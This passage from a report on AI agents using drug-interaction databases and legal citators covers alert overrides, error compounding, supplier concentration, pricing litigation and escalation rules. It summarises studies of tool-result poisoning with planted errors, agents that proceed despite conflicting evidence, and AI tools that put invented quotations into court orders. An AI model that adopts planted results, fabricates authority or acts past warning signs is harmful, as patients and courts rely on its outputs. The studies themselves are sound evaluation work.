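An agent that obeyed every alert would have blocked the orders in the third row, and one that ignored every alert would have allowed those in the second and fourth. If the accepted alerts were all justified, the first agent would have been wrong about 85% of alerts in Leuven and 41% in the Harvard practices, and the second about 15% and 59%. On the same assumption, the doctors were wrong about 3% and 19%, less often than either agent in both places.

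However, a needless block usually does less harm than a missed interaction. An agent that obeyed every alert would have blocked about 31 sound orders in Leuven for each mistaken override it prevented, but only about two in the Harvard practices. It could therefore have done better than the Harvard doctors if a missed interaction is more than about twice as harmful as a needless block. These estimates are rough, and the Harvard sample probably exaggerates how often the doctors there were wrong, because it came from the 62 who overrode alerts most.

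Most of the overridden alerts in Leuven came from correct entries that did not apply to the patient, but some alerts are themselves wrong. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two clinical pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all of high severity, and judged the content of 112 (17.3%) inappropriate, for example because it was incorrect or lacked evidence. In 28 cases the software warned of high potassium even though the product, such as a laxative with some potassium chloride, contained very little. A doctor would dismiss that alert at a glance, but an agent instructed to obey severe alerts would withhold the medicine, so it would make this kind of error worse almost every time.

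Doctors' overrides don't protect against omissions, because a missing interaction triggers no alert. Someone has to remember the interaction unprompted, and a language model may be as good at that as a busy doctor.

It is also unclear how much patients gain from alerts even when doctors respond. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but the fall in the targeted harmful interactions was not statistically significant. Perhaps the alerts were poor, or doctors ignored the good ones along with the bad. A trial in which an agent obeyed every alert would help separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have run one.

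Developers can have an agent check alerts against the patient's record instead of obeying or ignoring them all. Two kinds of interaction caused 82% of the Leuven alerts, and such an agent could have dismissed many of them. Half of all alerts concerned two anticoagulants. The system raised one whenever a doctor had prescribed both drugs within a 14-day window, even if the patient had switched from one to the other, which an agent could check from the dates. Another third concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a measurement on the heart tracing that signals a risk of dangerous rhythms when it is too long. The system ignored the patient's actual QT interval, which an agent could check on the tracing.

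An agent would have to check carefully, though. In 88 of the 8,159 anticoagulant overrides that the pharmacists reviewed, the patient really was on both drugs. Doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88 cases.

### Grades that become a yes or a no

When an agent acts on an interaction entry, it can reduce the severity rating, evidence grade and advice to a choice between holding the order and approving it. For two drugs that lengthen the QT interval, the useful advice may be to go ahead and repeat the heart tracing. A yes-or-no answer would either forbid a combination that the entry allows or leave out the repeat tracing.

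Hospitals simplified database entries long before they had AI agents. The drug interaction database used at a hospital in Leuven has eight severity categories. A panel of the hospital's doctors and pharmacists sorted interactions from the top three into three alert levels, and everything in the other five went automatically to the lowest level. A doctor can still ask for the original detail.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* shows how much depends on which alert levels remain. At a specialist hospital, 96.9% of the 3,427 mandatory alerts stopped the prescription, as did 54.2% of the 68,341 warnings and 1.0% of the 52,146 reminders, for a total of about 40,900 stopped prescriptions. The alerts covered doses, quantities and indications as well as interactions.

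An agent that held every prescription with an alert would have stopped about 124,000, three times as many as staff did. One that held only those with mandatory alerts would have missed 92% of the prescriptions that staff stopped. Staff let through almost half of the prescriptions with warnings, so no single rule for that level of alert can match their decisions. Whether they stopped one presumably depended on the patient's circumstances.

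People miss caveats too. Van De Sijpe and colleagues surveyed 173 doctors at the Leuven hospital, and only 27 had opened the detailed information behind an alert in the previous three months. An agent that retrieves the full entry every time starts with more information than most of those doctors had.

The agent may then leave the qualification out of its answer. In the test of revised medical guidelines described earlier, even the strongest model omitted something important from about 22% of its answers. The risk is greatest when the agent is talking to a patient, who can't tell that "monitor closely" is missing. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents drop the grade or the advice from an interaction entry. A developer could easily test this by comparing a few hundred agent messages with the entries they relied on.

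### Ten medicines, 45 lookups

A low error rate for each lookup can become a high one for each patient. Ten medicines make 45 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of a wrong entry, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that all 45 entries are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 45 times, or 64%. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

1 − 0.99⁴⁵ = 36%

If a citator had a 1% chance of showing the wrong signal for each case, a brief citing 30 cases would have a 26% chance of relying on at least one wrong signal.

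The 1% is only an illustration because the true rate is unknown, and errors in drug databases are unlikely to be independent. For example, one misjudgement about a drug's effect on a liver enzyme can make many entries wrong at once. Without assuming independence, a 1% error rate per pair means the chance of at least one error could be anywhere from 1%, if the errors always occur together, to 45%, if no patient ever has more than one.

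A more realistic model treats the drug as the source of the error. Suppose editors sometimes misjudge a drug, and every entry involving that drug is then wrong. For each pair to keep a 1% chance of error, the chance of misjudging any one drug must be about 0.5%. The results are very different:

| Medicines | Pairs | Chance of at least one error, pairs independent | Chance of at least one error, drugs misjudged |
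|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% | 5% |
| 20 | 190 | 85% | 10% |

In both models, the average patient with ten medicines has 0.45 wrong entries. When errors come from individual drugs, fewer patients have any error, but those who do have about nine. An agent might notice nine odd results more readily than one, but it might also take them as confirming one another, even though all nine come from the same mistake.

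Checking ten medicines for interactions means checking 45 pairs, whether an agent or a pharmacist's software does it, so the errors that accumulate across those pairs are only inherited from the database. The agent makes them worse when it acts on results that the pharmacist would have dismissed, or when it runs many more checks. An agent that rechecks a patient's whole list at each renewal has more chances to act on the same wrong entry. More checks also catch more real interactions, and leaving a list of ten medicines unchecked would usually be worse.

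### One supplier for many hospitals

A wrong entry from a supplier can affect every customer at once, whereas a pharmacist who misremembers an interaction endangers only their own patients. A few suppliers serve much of the market. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2001) described the market for drug data that plugs into pharmacy software. Until 1998, FDB and Medi-Span competed strongly with each other and had little or no other competition. Then FDB's owner, Hearst, bought Medi-Span. According to the complaint, some customers' fees more than doubled or tripled, and virtually all of them paid.

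Hearst settled the case by selling Medi-Span to a Wolters Kluwer subsidiary and giving up $19 million in profits, according to the FTC. FDB and Medi-Span are separate again, and hospitals can also choose Micromedex or Multum. But changing supplier is still a major decision, and hospitals seldom pay two suppliers to do the same job.

The July 2026 agreement between Epic and Wolters Kluwer shows how concentration can grow for good reasons. Pennic reports that the package includes patient education material as well as Medi-Span and Lexidrug. It is also aimed at state hospitals, tribal health organisations and small practices. These institutions often lack the staff to test separate products, and the package is already validated for Epic's system.

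When a clinic buys its drug information as a package, the automatic alert, the reference a pharmacist opens to check the alert, and the patient's leaflet all come from one company. If these products share evidence or editors, a mistake could appear in all three, and the pharmacist's check would seem to confirm it. The package may still make patients safer, because many of these clinics might otherwise have had weaker checks or none.

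When hospitals rely on the same database supplier, they are more likely to share an error, though the average number of errors doesn't rise. Suppose ten hospitals each face a 1% chance that their database is wrong about a particular drug pair. On average 0.1 hospitals have the wrong entry, whether they use ten independent suppliers or one. With ten suppliers, an error usually affects a single hospital, and comparison with the other nine might expose it. With one supplier, there is a 1% chance that all ten are wrong together, and comparing their entries wouldn't reveal the error. But a single correction would fix the entry for everyone.

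Databases sold under different brands can share a source. The Leuven hospital uses DelphiCare, a Belgian product that its publisher built on ABDATA, a German database, so an error in ABDATA could reach hospitals in both countries even if they use different suppliers.

Hospitals switch off or regrade alerts, as the Leuven panel did, so the same wrong entry may interrupt a doctor in one hospital and be barely visible in another. An agent that queries a publisher's MCP server directly could bypass those local decisions. Hospitals would then get fresher data but lose a layer of review, unless developers also apply the local settings to the agent.

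### The published wholesale prices

Litigation over FDB's drug prices in the 2000s shows what can happen when payment systems take a reference figure as given. Insurers and government programmes used a published figure called the average wholesale price (AWP) to decide how much to pay pharmacies. Publishers usually calculated the AWP by adding a fixed percentage to the price wholesalers paid the manufacturer, so despite its name, it was not an average of what wholesalers charged.

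*New England Carpenters Health Benefits Fund v. First Databank, Inc* (Saris, 2009), a Massachusetts federal judge's ruling on a proposed settlement, summarises the allegations, many of which the defendants disputed. Insurance funds and consumers alleged that in 2001 FDB and McKesson, a drug wholesaler, secretly agreed to raise the markup from 20% to 25% on more than 400 brand-name drugs, including Lipitor and Prozac. FDB had told customers that it surveyed wholesalers to establish the price, but the plaintiffs said this was untrue. The two companies allegedly hid the increases by making them only when a manufacturer announced some other price change. The scheme allegedly ended in March 2005.

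A drug that cost wholesalers $100 shows the effect. Insurers typically paid pharmacies the AWP minus about 15%, plus a dispensing fee:

| | 20% markup | 25% markup |
|---|---|---|
| Published AWP | $120.00 | $125.00 |
| Insurer pays (AWP minus 15%) | $102.00 | $106.25 |
| Amount above the $100 cost | $2.00 | $6.25 |

The published figure rose by about 4%, but the pharmacy's margin before the dispensing fee more than tripled. McKesson allegedly wanted the larger margin because the pharmacies were its customers.

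The FTC complaint described drug data files, including prices, as made to integrate with other computer systems, and the contracts used a formula to calculate payments from the published price. The error therefore spread without anyone deciding whether to accept it for each prescription, and in effect it was accepted every time.

Checking a second publisher would not have helped. When Medi-Span became independent again, the government tried to restore competition by requiring FDB to supply Medi-Span with pricing data for several years. Medi-Span published the same figures, according to the complaint that Saris summarises, so an insurer who compared the two publishers would have found that they agreed. Medi-Span allegedly went on publishing inflated prices after FDB stopped supplying data. The plaintiffs accused it only of negligence and conceded that this was their weaker case.

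The pharmacies were in a good position to notice the mistake, since they knew both what they paid for a drug and what they received for it. But they gained from it, and Saris observed that none of them had protested. Similarly, the hospital faults described earlier lasted because the people who saw the output had no reason to complain.

When FDB first agreed to settle, it said it had done nothing wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm to Phase Out Wholesale Drug Price List* (2006). Saris rejected that settlement but approved a revised one in 2009, writing that documents strongly supported a finding of liability against both FDB and McKesson. FDB and Medi-Span together paid $2.7 million and returned the markup to 20% for 1,442 product codes. McKesson settled for $350 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *McKesson Corp. Pays U.S. More Than $190 Million*, it also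 paid the federal government more than $190 million in 2012, without admitting liability, to resolve related claims about Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Saris called AWP "a faux inflated price unrelated to actual drug prices", but customers found it hard to give up. In early 2011, 45 states still used it to set Medicaid payments, many of them with FDB's data, according to *Replacing Average Wholesale Price*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. FDB was due to stop publishing the figure that September, and 20 states had no definite plan for replacing it. Ten planned to get AWPs from another publisher.

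Unlike a typical wrong interaction entry, the inflated markup was allegedly deliberate. It also went straight into a formula, while an interaction entry usually passes through a model or a person that could flag it. Automation might also have exposed the scheme. A program that compared each drug's AWP with its manufacturer's price over time could have detected the same five-point jump across hundreds of drugs. The payment systems used one price at a time and did not check for patterns.

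### Invented text in court orders

An AI agent can copy an error from a reference, but an AI system can also introduce one into the material a reference is built from. Citators are exposed to this because they are compiled from court opinions, and some judges' staff now draft with AI.

In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that a lawyer for CorMedix then wrote to him listing the errors in the opinion. Neals had misstated the outcomes of three cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. He withdrew the opinion on 23 July and filed a corrected version in August. He later explained in a letter, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that a law school intern had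 used ChatGPT for the research.

The second order, by Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that limited the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion. According to The Washington Times (2025), the order attributed invented text to the law and named people who were not parties to the case. Wingate (2025) wrote to the head of the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that the court had posted an early draft by mistake. The court replaced the order three days later.

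The CorMedix errors would be harder for a citator to catch. If an opinion cites a case that does not exist, the publisher's software finds no match, which gives an editor a reason to look. But most of the false statements in the CorMedix opinion concerned real cases. Neals wrote, for example, that the court in *Dang v. Amarin* had applied the "core operations doctrine", under which judges assume that executives know about problems with their main products. That court had rejected the plaintiffs' argument under the doctrine and dismissed their complaint.

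Citation software would link the two cases correctly, and an editor who relied on Neals's wording might record that a later court had followed *Dang*. The label would describe the later opinion accurately but mislead anyone who wanted to know what *Dang* decided. A research agent that found the sentence could repeat the false holding in a brief, and a judge who trusted the brief could repeat it in another opinion. Each new opinion would make the false holding look better established.

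The first part of such a chain did occur. Before Neals withdrew the opinion, the plaintiffs' lawyers in another securities lawsuit had already filed a notice citing it as support. They agreed to withdraw the notice after the opposing lawyers pointed out the errors. In both lawsuits, lawyers with a client's interests at stake found the mistakes. That incentive would be absent in a system that only collected and indexed opinions.

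Nobody seems to have published evidence that the text of either order reached Westlaw, Lexis or Bloomberg Law, or that a citator labelled any case because of it. The CorMedix opinion probably did reach them, because it stood for at least three weeks and commercial publishers routinely collect federal opinions. The Mississippi draft stood for only three days. If the publishers added either text, they may have removed it promptly.

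Removing an error depends partly on how courts handle their mistakes. Wingate took the faulty order out of public view so that nobody would cite it, but a copy remains on the docket as an exhibit to a motion, where a system that searches filings as well as opinions might still find it. Wingate noted that no policy governs how courts should mark an opinion after changing its substance. The Mississippi docket records the replacement because the clerk chose to note it.

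Neals has since banned clerks and interns from drafting with AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* (2025). Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft, with every cited case printed from Westlaw and attached. These steps should keep invented text out of new orders, but they don't remove any copies of the old ones. In an afternoon, a librarian with access to the commercial databases could look for such copies by searching for the quotations that CorMedix's lawyer listed, then check what the citators show for the three cases whose outcomes Neals misstated.

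## What is gained by comparing several databases

An agent that consults a second database can catch an error in the first, unless the second contains the same error. How much it gains depends on how independent the databases are and what the agent does when they differ.

### Three rules for combining databases

An agent that consults several databases needs a rule for combining their entries into one decision. It can warn if any database lists the drug pair, warn only if all of them do, or follow the majority, which requires at least three databases.

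Suppose that each database lists 70% of dangerous drug pairs and leaves out 90% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Two databases will both miss a dangerous pair 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so an agent that warns if either lists the pair catches 91%. But both will leave out a harmless pair only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the agent wrongly warns about 19% of harmless pairs.

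An agent that warns only if both databases list a pair misses more dangerous pairs but raises fewer false alarms. It catches 49% of the dangerous pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones (0.1 × 0.1). With three databases and a majority rule, the agent catches 78% of the dangerous pairs, which is the sum of the cases where all three databases list the pair (0.7³ = 0.343) and those where exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). By the same calculation, it correctly leaves 97% of the harmless pairs unflagged.

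The table applies these rates to 10,000 pairs, of which 2%, or 200, are truly dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous pairs caught | Harmless pairs left alone | Correct warnings | Needless warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One database | 70% | 90% | 140 | 980 | 12.5% |
| Any of two | 91% | 81% | 182 | 1,862 | 9% |
| Both of two | 49% | 99% | 98 | 98 | 50% |
| Two of three | 78% | 97% | 157 | 274 | 36% |

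Most warnings are needless under nearly every rule because harmless drug pairs are much more common than dangerous ones. Warning when either of two databases lists a pair catches 42 more dangerous pairs than using one database, but it also produces 882 more needless warnings, or 21 for each additional catch. This is worthwhile only if a missed interaction does more than 21 times as much harm as a needless warning.

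The majority rule beats a single database on both counts here, but only because each database catches more than half of the dangerous pairs. If each catches a share *s*, the majority of three catches 3*s*² − 2*s*³, which is larger than *s* only when *s* is above 50%. In the test on interactions with drugs of abuse described earlier, the three best references each listed about 43%. Three independent references that good would catch 40% by majority vote, slightly fewer than one alone. An agent that warned if any of the three listed the pair would catch 81%.

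### Databases that share their mistakes

Real databases tend to miss the same pairs. Suppose the second database misses 80% of the dangerous pairs that the first one misses. Both then miss 24% of them (0.3 × 0.8), and warning if either lists the pair catches only 76%, instead of 91%. Suppose also that the second database repeats 80% of the first one's needless warnings. The loss then shows up mostly in what agreement is worth:

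| | One database | Two, independent errors | Two, 80% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pairs that at least one lists | 70% | 91% | 76% |
| Chance that a pair is dangerous if every database lists it | 12.5% | 50% | 14% |
| Chance that a pair is dangerous if none lists it | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

When an independent database confirms a warning, the chance that the warning is correct rises from one in eight to one in two. When the second database shares most of its errors with the first, confirmation barely raises that chance, although the agent sees two matching entries either way.

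The 80% is an assumption, but the study of DrugBank and NDF-RT by Peters and colleagues gives one real figure. DrugBank lacked 149 of the 360 dangerous pairs on the US government list, and NDF-RT lacked 88 of those 149 (59%). Together the two sources contained 272 pairs (76%), compared with 59% for DrugBank alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have contained about 82%. The second source was still clearly worth having, though neither was good on its own.

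Databases can share errors when one supplies data to another. Drugs.com is the clearest example, although descriptions of its suppliers vary. Its *About Us* page, updated in November 2023, lists the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, Multum and Micromedex among them. *Potential drug-drug interactions of antiretrovirals and antimicrobials detected by three databases* (Vivithanaporn, Kongratanapasert and colleagues, 2021) adds Lexicomp.

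However, Drugs.com doesn't include every interaction listed by Micromedex, one of its suppliers. In *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications*, the Bangkok study described earlier, Drugs.com lacked 163 of the 724 pairs that Micromedex listed. The totals in *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID* imply that it lacked 54 of 271 in July 2023. Peters and colleagues used Drugs.com to look up Multum's entries, so its interaction checker may rely mainly on Multum and use the other suppliers for other material. If so, Drugs.com is a better check on Micromedex than the list of suppliers suggests, but it is no use as a check on Multum.

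Publishers with no commercial connection can still share errors because their editors read much the same material. The Medical Letter's *Drug Interactions*, an American reference, relies mainly on published clinical reports and manufacturers' prescribing information. If a manufacturer never tested a combination, every editorial team starts with the same gap in the evidence. Comparing databases can show that editors read the evidence differently, but not that the evidence was bad.

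Shared sources are most harmful when an agent follows the majority, because two databases may repeat the same opinion. Vivithanaporn and colleagues compared Micromedex, Drugs.com and the University of Liverpool's HIV database on 93 HIV drugs and other medicines for infections. For 76 pairs, Liverpool's editors reported a potential interaction or advised against the combination, while Micromedex and Drugs.com listed a minor interaction or had no entry. An agent that followed the majority would overrule the specialist database on all 76 pairs, possibly because of entries that came from the same source.

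Liverpool's editors may not have been right about those pairs. For example, nobody had studied the HIV drug atazanavir with the antibiotic azithromycin, and Liverpool graded its evidence as very low, but both drugs can lengthen the QT interval and atazanavir might raise azithromycin levels. A cautious editor would list that pair, while one who required stronger evidence would leave it out. A developer concerned with HIV patients could let the specialist database override the others on HIV drugs, which a simple vote among databases does not allow.

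### What a second database has added

Several studies advise pharmacists to consult more than one database. The Bangkok researchers, for example, recommend at least two. They did not test whether pharmacists with two databases made better decisions, but their figures show what each database added to the other:

| Rating of the added pairs | Pairs only in Drugs.com | Pairs only in Micromedex |
|---|---|---|
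| Contraindicated | Grade not used | 1 |
| Major | 9 | 17 |
| Moderate | 504 | 144 |
| Minor | 48 | 1 |
| Total | 561 | 163 |

Nine of the 27 pairs in the top two rows are probably not real differences. Micromedex listed two salts of metoprolol, a blood pressure drug, as separate medicines, while Drugs.com listed plain metoprolol. Metoprolol's interactions with clonidine, diltiazem and verapamil therefore count as six major pairs missing from Drugs.com and three missing from Micromedex. An agent that matched drugs by name would report nine conflicts where the publishers probably agree.

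A hospital that had Micromedex and added Drugs.com would then have gained six major warnings and 552 lesser ones. The six look valuable, since five involve amiloride or spironolactone, diuretics that make the body retain potassium, taken together or with olmesartan or azilsartan, two blood pressure drugs that also raise potassium. These five closely resemble the combinations that David Juurlink found missing from the 2004 comparison of four references. Only two of the seven drugs from olmesartan's group on the Bangkok list appear among the missing major pairs, so the gap in Micromedex was probably an oversight.

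The 12 severe pairs that Micromedex would have added to Drugs.com are less convincing. Five are combinations of diabetes drugs, including metformin with pioglitazone, which doctors prescribe together because the two control blood sugar better than either does alone. So a second database helped a little in this study, but users had to find the useful additions among hundreds of moderate and minor entries.

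A hospital in Cambridge, England, used extra databases to decide which warnings it could safely stop showing. *When is a drug interaction, not a drug interaction?*, by Hermes-DeSantis, Cadman and colleagues, describes 846 different warnings that the hospital's Epic record system raised in November 2015. British clinical pharmacists, who also consulted Stockley's, proposed downgrading 477 of them to moderate so that they would no longer interrupt doctors. A senior pharmacist in the United States then looked up the 477 in Lexicomp, Micromedex and Facts & Comparisons.

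The three American databases gave the same rating to only 85 of the 477 interactions. They agreed that 68 did not need an entry, two were moderate and 15 were major. If the hospital had downgraded only the warnings that all three databases supported downgrading, it would have downgraded 70 instead of 477. The poster counts all 85 as agreement to downgrade, which can't be right for the 15 rated major. Those 15 are the most useful result, because local experts wanted to silence the warnings and three other editorial teams took them seriously. A hospital panel could re-examine them in an afternoon.

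### The Engel test

The only recent comparison of this kind for citators covers a single case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, a 2021 New York decision on the time limit for foreclosure lawsuits. *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*, an article by Bob Ambrogi on the blog LawSites, reports that John Rizner, the product manager who led the development of Filevine's citator, looked up the case in Westlaw and Lexis and filtered the results to show only negative treatment in reported opinions. Westlaw listed 28 opinions and Lexis 13, and by Rizner's count the two sets overlapped by about 41%.

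He does not appear to have given the number of shared opinions, but it follows from the other figures. If the two lists share *x* opinions, they contain 41 − *x* different ones in total (28 + 13 − *x*). An overlap of 41% means that *x*/(41 − *x*) is about 0.41, so *x* is 12, since 12/29 is 41.4%. The percentage can't be a share of either list alone, because no whole number of shared opinions comes to 41% of 28 or of 13.

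| | Opinions |
|---|---|
| In both Westlaw and Lexis | 12 |
| Only in Westlaw | 16 |
| Only in Lexis | 1 |
| In at least one | 29 |

Rizner said that a firm with only Lexis might miss opinions because it lacked Westlaw, "or vice versa". For this case, a lawyer with only Lexis would have missed 16 opinions, while one with only Westlaw would have missed one. The two lists overlapped by only 41% because Westlaw's was much longer and contained nearly all of Lexis's, so a low overlap does not show that each citator has much to add.

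The test doesn't show that Westlaw's longer list was better. Rizner did not report whether the 16 additional opinions criticised *Engel*, and some may be mild distinctions that Shepard's editors chose not to label. Both citators may also have missed the same opinions. Rizner's employer sells a rival product, and he chose the case. Hellyer's study of 357 relationships gives a better idea of the general pattern. He found that Shepard's and KeyCite had broadly similar failure rates, so Lexis might have the longer list for another case.

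Rizner also cited a 2013 study by Susan Nevelow Mart, which found that the Westlaw and Lexis citator systems shared only about a third of the relevant results. The study was about how well the systems find relevant cases, so it applies more to an agent that uses a citator to look for authorities than to one that checks whether a case is still good law.

### Asking the same database again

If three independent databases each miss 30% of dangerous drug pairs, 2.7% of those pairs will be missing from all three. Querying just one of the databases three times would still miss 30%, because each query returns the same result.

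The experiments by Yang and colleagues show agents making this mistake. Most of the agents made more tool calls when the researchers had altered the results, especially when running calculations, which suggests that they suspected a problem. But the researchers had fixed the error for each question in advance. The calculation tool multiplied every number by the same wrong factor each time, the second agent returned the same false summary, and even searches with new wording led to pages edited to support the same wrong answer. An agent may well take the repeated result as confirmation.

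Several agents voting on an answer have the same weakness if they use the same source or the same model. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) used three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro to determine the outcomes of 1,499 forecasting questions. The agents disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%). An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 then settled those questions and overruled the majority on about 34 of them (26%).

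The vote could not correct a mistake that all three agents made, and the paper warns that such mistakes remain. It lists situations in which nearly all current agents fail, such as websites where the user has to fill in a search form. Some of the hardest questions required an agent to confirm that something had not happened when nobody would have reported it if it had. Confirming that two drugs do not interact is a similar task, since studies that find no interaction are less likely to attract attention.

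A repeated lookup can be informative if the agent changes the query. An agent that finds no entry for metoprolol with diltiazem could try metoprolol succinate, or the individual ingredients of a combination tablet. That would reveal a problem with names or codes, but not an interaction that the editors had left out.

### How many cases disagreement would send to a person

A developer can also use a conflict between databases to decide when the agent should escalate, that is, pass the case to a person. In the worked example with independent errors, the two databases sort 10,000 pairs as follows:

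| | Pairs | Truly dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both list the pair | 196 | 98 | 50% |
| Only one lists it | 1,848 | 84 | 4.5% |
| Neither lists it | 7,956 | 18 | 0.2% |

A drug pair on which the two databases disagree is about 20 times as likely to be dangerous as one that neither lists, so disagreement helps identify pairs worth reviewing. But referring every disputed pair to a pharmacist would mean reviewing 18% of all pairs, and 95% of those would be harmless.

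If the databases share 80% of their errors, the number of disputed pairs drops to 416. Only 24 of those pairs are dangerous, and another 48 dangerous pairs pass through because neither database lists them. A low escalation rate can therefore mean that the databases are accurate or that they make the same errors, and a developer can't tell which from the rate alone.

Whether a 4.5% chance of danger justifies an interruption depends on the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's own decision is right, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a person's review. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average, and escalating costs *R*. The agent should therefore escalate whenever

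*p* < 1 − *R*/*E*

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate when it is less than 75% sure. In the worked example, an agent that approved a disputed pair would be right about 95.5% of the time, so it should escalate if a missed interaction costs more than 22 times as much as a review. If a pharmacist's review costs $5, that threshold is an average of $110 per missed interaction. Many dangerous interactions would easily cost more than that on average, even though most patients who take a risky combination come to no harm.

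Data from the two Thai studies give a sense of the real workload. Both compare Micromedex with Drugs.com.

| | 84 drugs for metabolic syndrome | 60 drugs common in long COVID |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 3,486 | 1,770 |
| Listed in only one database | 724 (20.8%) | 271 (15.3%) |
| Rated major or contraindicated in only one database | 75 (2.2%) | 130 (7.3%) |
| Average disputed listings for a patient on ten of the drugs | 9.3 | 6.9 |
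| Average disputed severe ratings for the same patient | 1.0 | 3.3 |

An agent that asked a pharmacist about every disputed listing would refer about seven to nine of the 45 pairs for each such patient. If it asked only when the databases disagreed about whether an interaction was severe, it would refer about one to three. The narrower rule is workable for patients on many medicines, but it would miss any dangerous pair that one database rates as moderate and the other omits.

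These percentages give equal weight to every pair on the drug lists, but doctors prescribe some pairs more often than others. Of the 35.5 million prescribed pairs that Peters and colleagues checked, DrugBank and NDF-RT disagreed on about 1.2 million, or 3.4%. At that rate, a patient on ten medicines would have one or two disputed pairs, and a patient on three would usually have none.

The commercial databases differ in how many alerts they raise. In the simulation by Fung and colleagues, Micromedex raised 120 more alerts per 1,000 prescriptions than FDB. At a clinic with 200 prescriptions a day, an agent that consulted both and escalated every alert they disagreed on would therefore escalate at least 24 a day, even if Micromedex had raised all of FDB's alerts. Micromedex alone would have raised 29. When one database lists far more than the other, escalating the disagreements is almost the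 same as escalating everything in the longer list.

Disagreement between citators is an even less selective signal. At least one of the three main citators disagreed with the others on 304 of the 357 relationships in Hellyer's sample, so an agent that referred every conflict to a lawyer would refer 85% of the relationships. That may be acceptable, because most cases have only a few negative citations and a careful lawyer would want to see those anyway.

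### Whether agents act on a conflict

All these estimates assume that an agent notices a conflict and stops. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 models and 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task the agent should complete and an almost identical one it should refuse or ask about. In one example, the agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version. The file's own data gives 2024, but the official registry gives 2025. A model scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero.

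Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight reasons to stop that the researchers tested. The models handled 28% of those pairs correctly on average, barely above the 25% that random guessing could achieve, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, handled 40%. They did well on tasks they should complete but poorly when they should stop. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, the agent had already seen the decisive information in 74% of the failures and carried on. Newer models may do better, but the improvement would have to come from something other than general ability, since models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at stopping.

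The obvious remedy is to have ordinary software make the comparison instead of the model. It can fetch both entries, match the drug names, compare the entries, and block the order until a person has looked at it. The software can't miss a conflict that it has a rule for, but it can't determine whether the conflict matters for a particular patient. The clinic still has to choose which conflicts count, for example by choosing between disputed listings and disputed severe ratings.

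If developers set no rule for conflicts between sources, which source an agent follows depends on the model. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studied conflicts between a user's stored preferences and a developer's written procedures. Over 1,383 runs, the share of decided cases in which the agent followed the procedure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the model and the kind of conflict. When a procedure required an irreversible action that the user's preferences forbade, GPT-OSS-20B usually followed the preferences, while two Llama models usually followed the procedure. Neither source was a reference database, but a clinic that replaced one model with another could see a similar reversal in which of two conflicting drug entries its agent follows.

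Developers can also add instructions about conflicts to the prompt. The earlier account of web search covered two that Yang and colleagues tested. One told models to compare results with prior knowledge, and the other told them to verify conflicting results with one substantially different query aimed at an independent source. They also tested an instruction to report any conflict to the user and explain which claim the model had used. The table adds that instruction and the other two tools, and shows how often six models adopted a planted error.

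| Instruction | Web search | Second agent's summary | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify with a different query | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose the conflict | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Yang and colleagues favour the verification instruction because, unlike the comparison with prior knowledge, it barely reduced accuracy when results were correct. Its benefit varied widely, however. With the instruction, GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of wrong calculations fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, but it adopted wrong search results slightly more often. For papers published after the models' training data ended, verification made almost no difference (58.2% without it and 58.3% with it). Drug and legal agents will often be consulting information that is newer than their training data.

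The test also made verification unusually hard. Agents were told to find an independent source, but every source they could reach contained the same planted error. The instruction could work much better for a drug agent with access to a second, separately edited database, which would sometimes have the correct entry. Nobody seems to have run that experiment, which would need only two interaction databases and a list of drug pairs that a panel has already ruled on.

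DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to teach models when to escalate. They gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each situation. The models differed widely in how accurate the rule had to be before they acted. GPT-5-mini acted more than half the time once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, needed about 91%.

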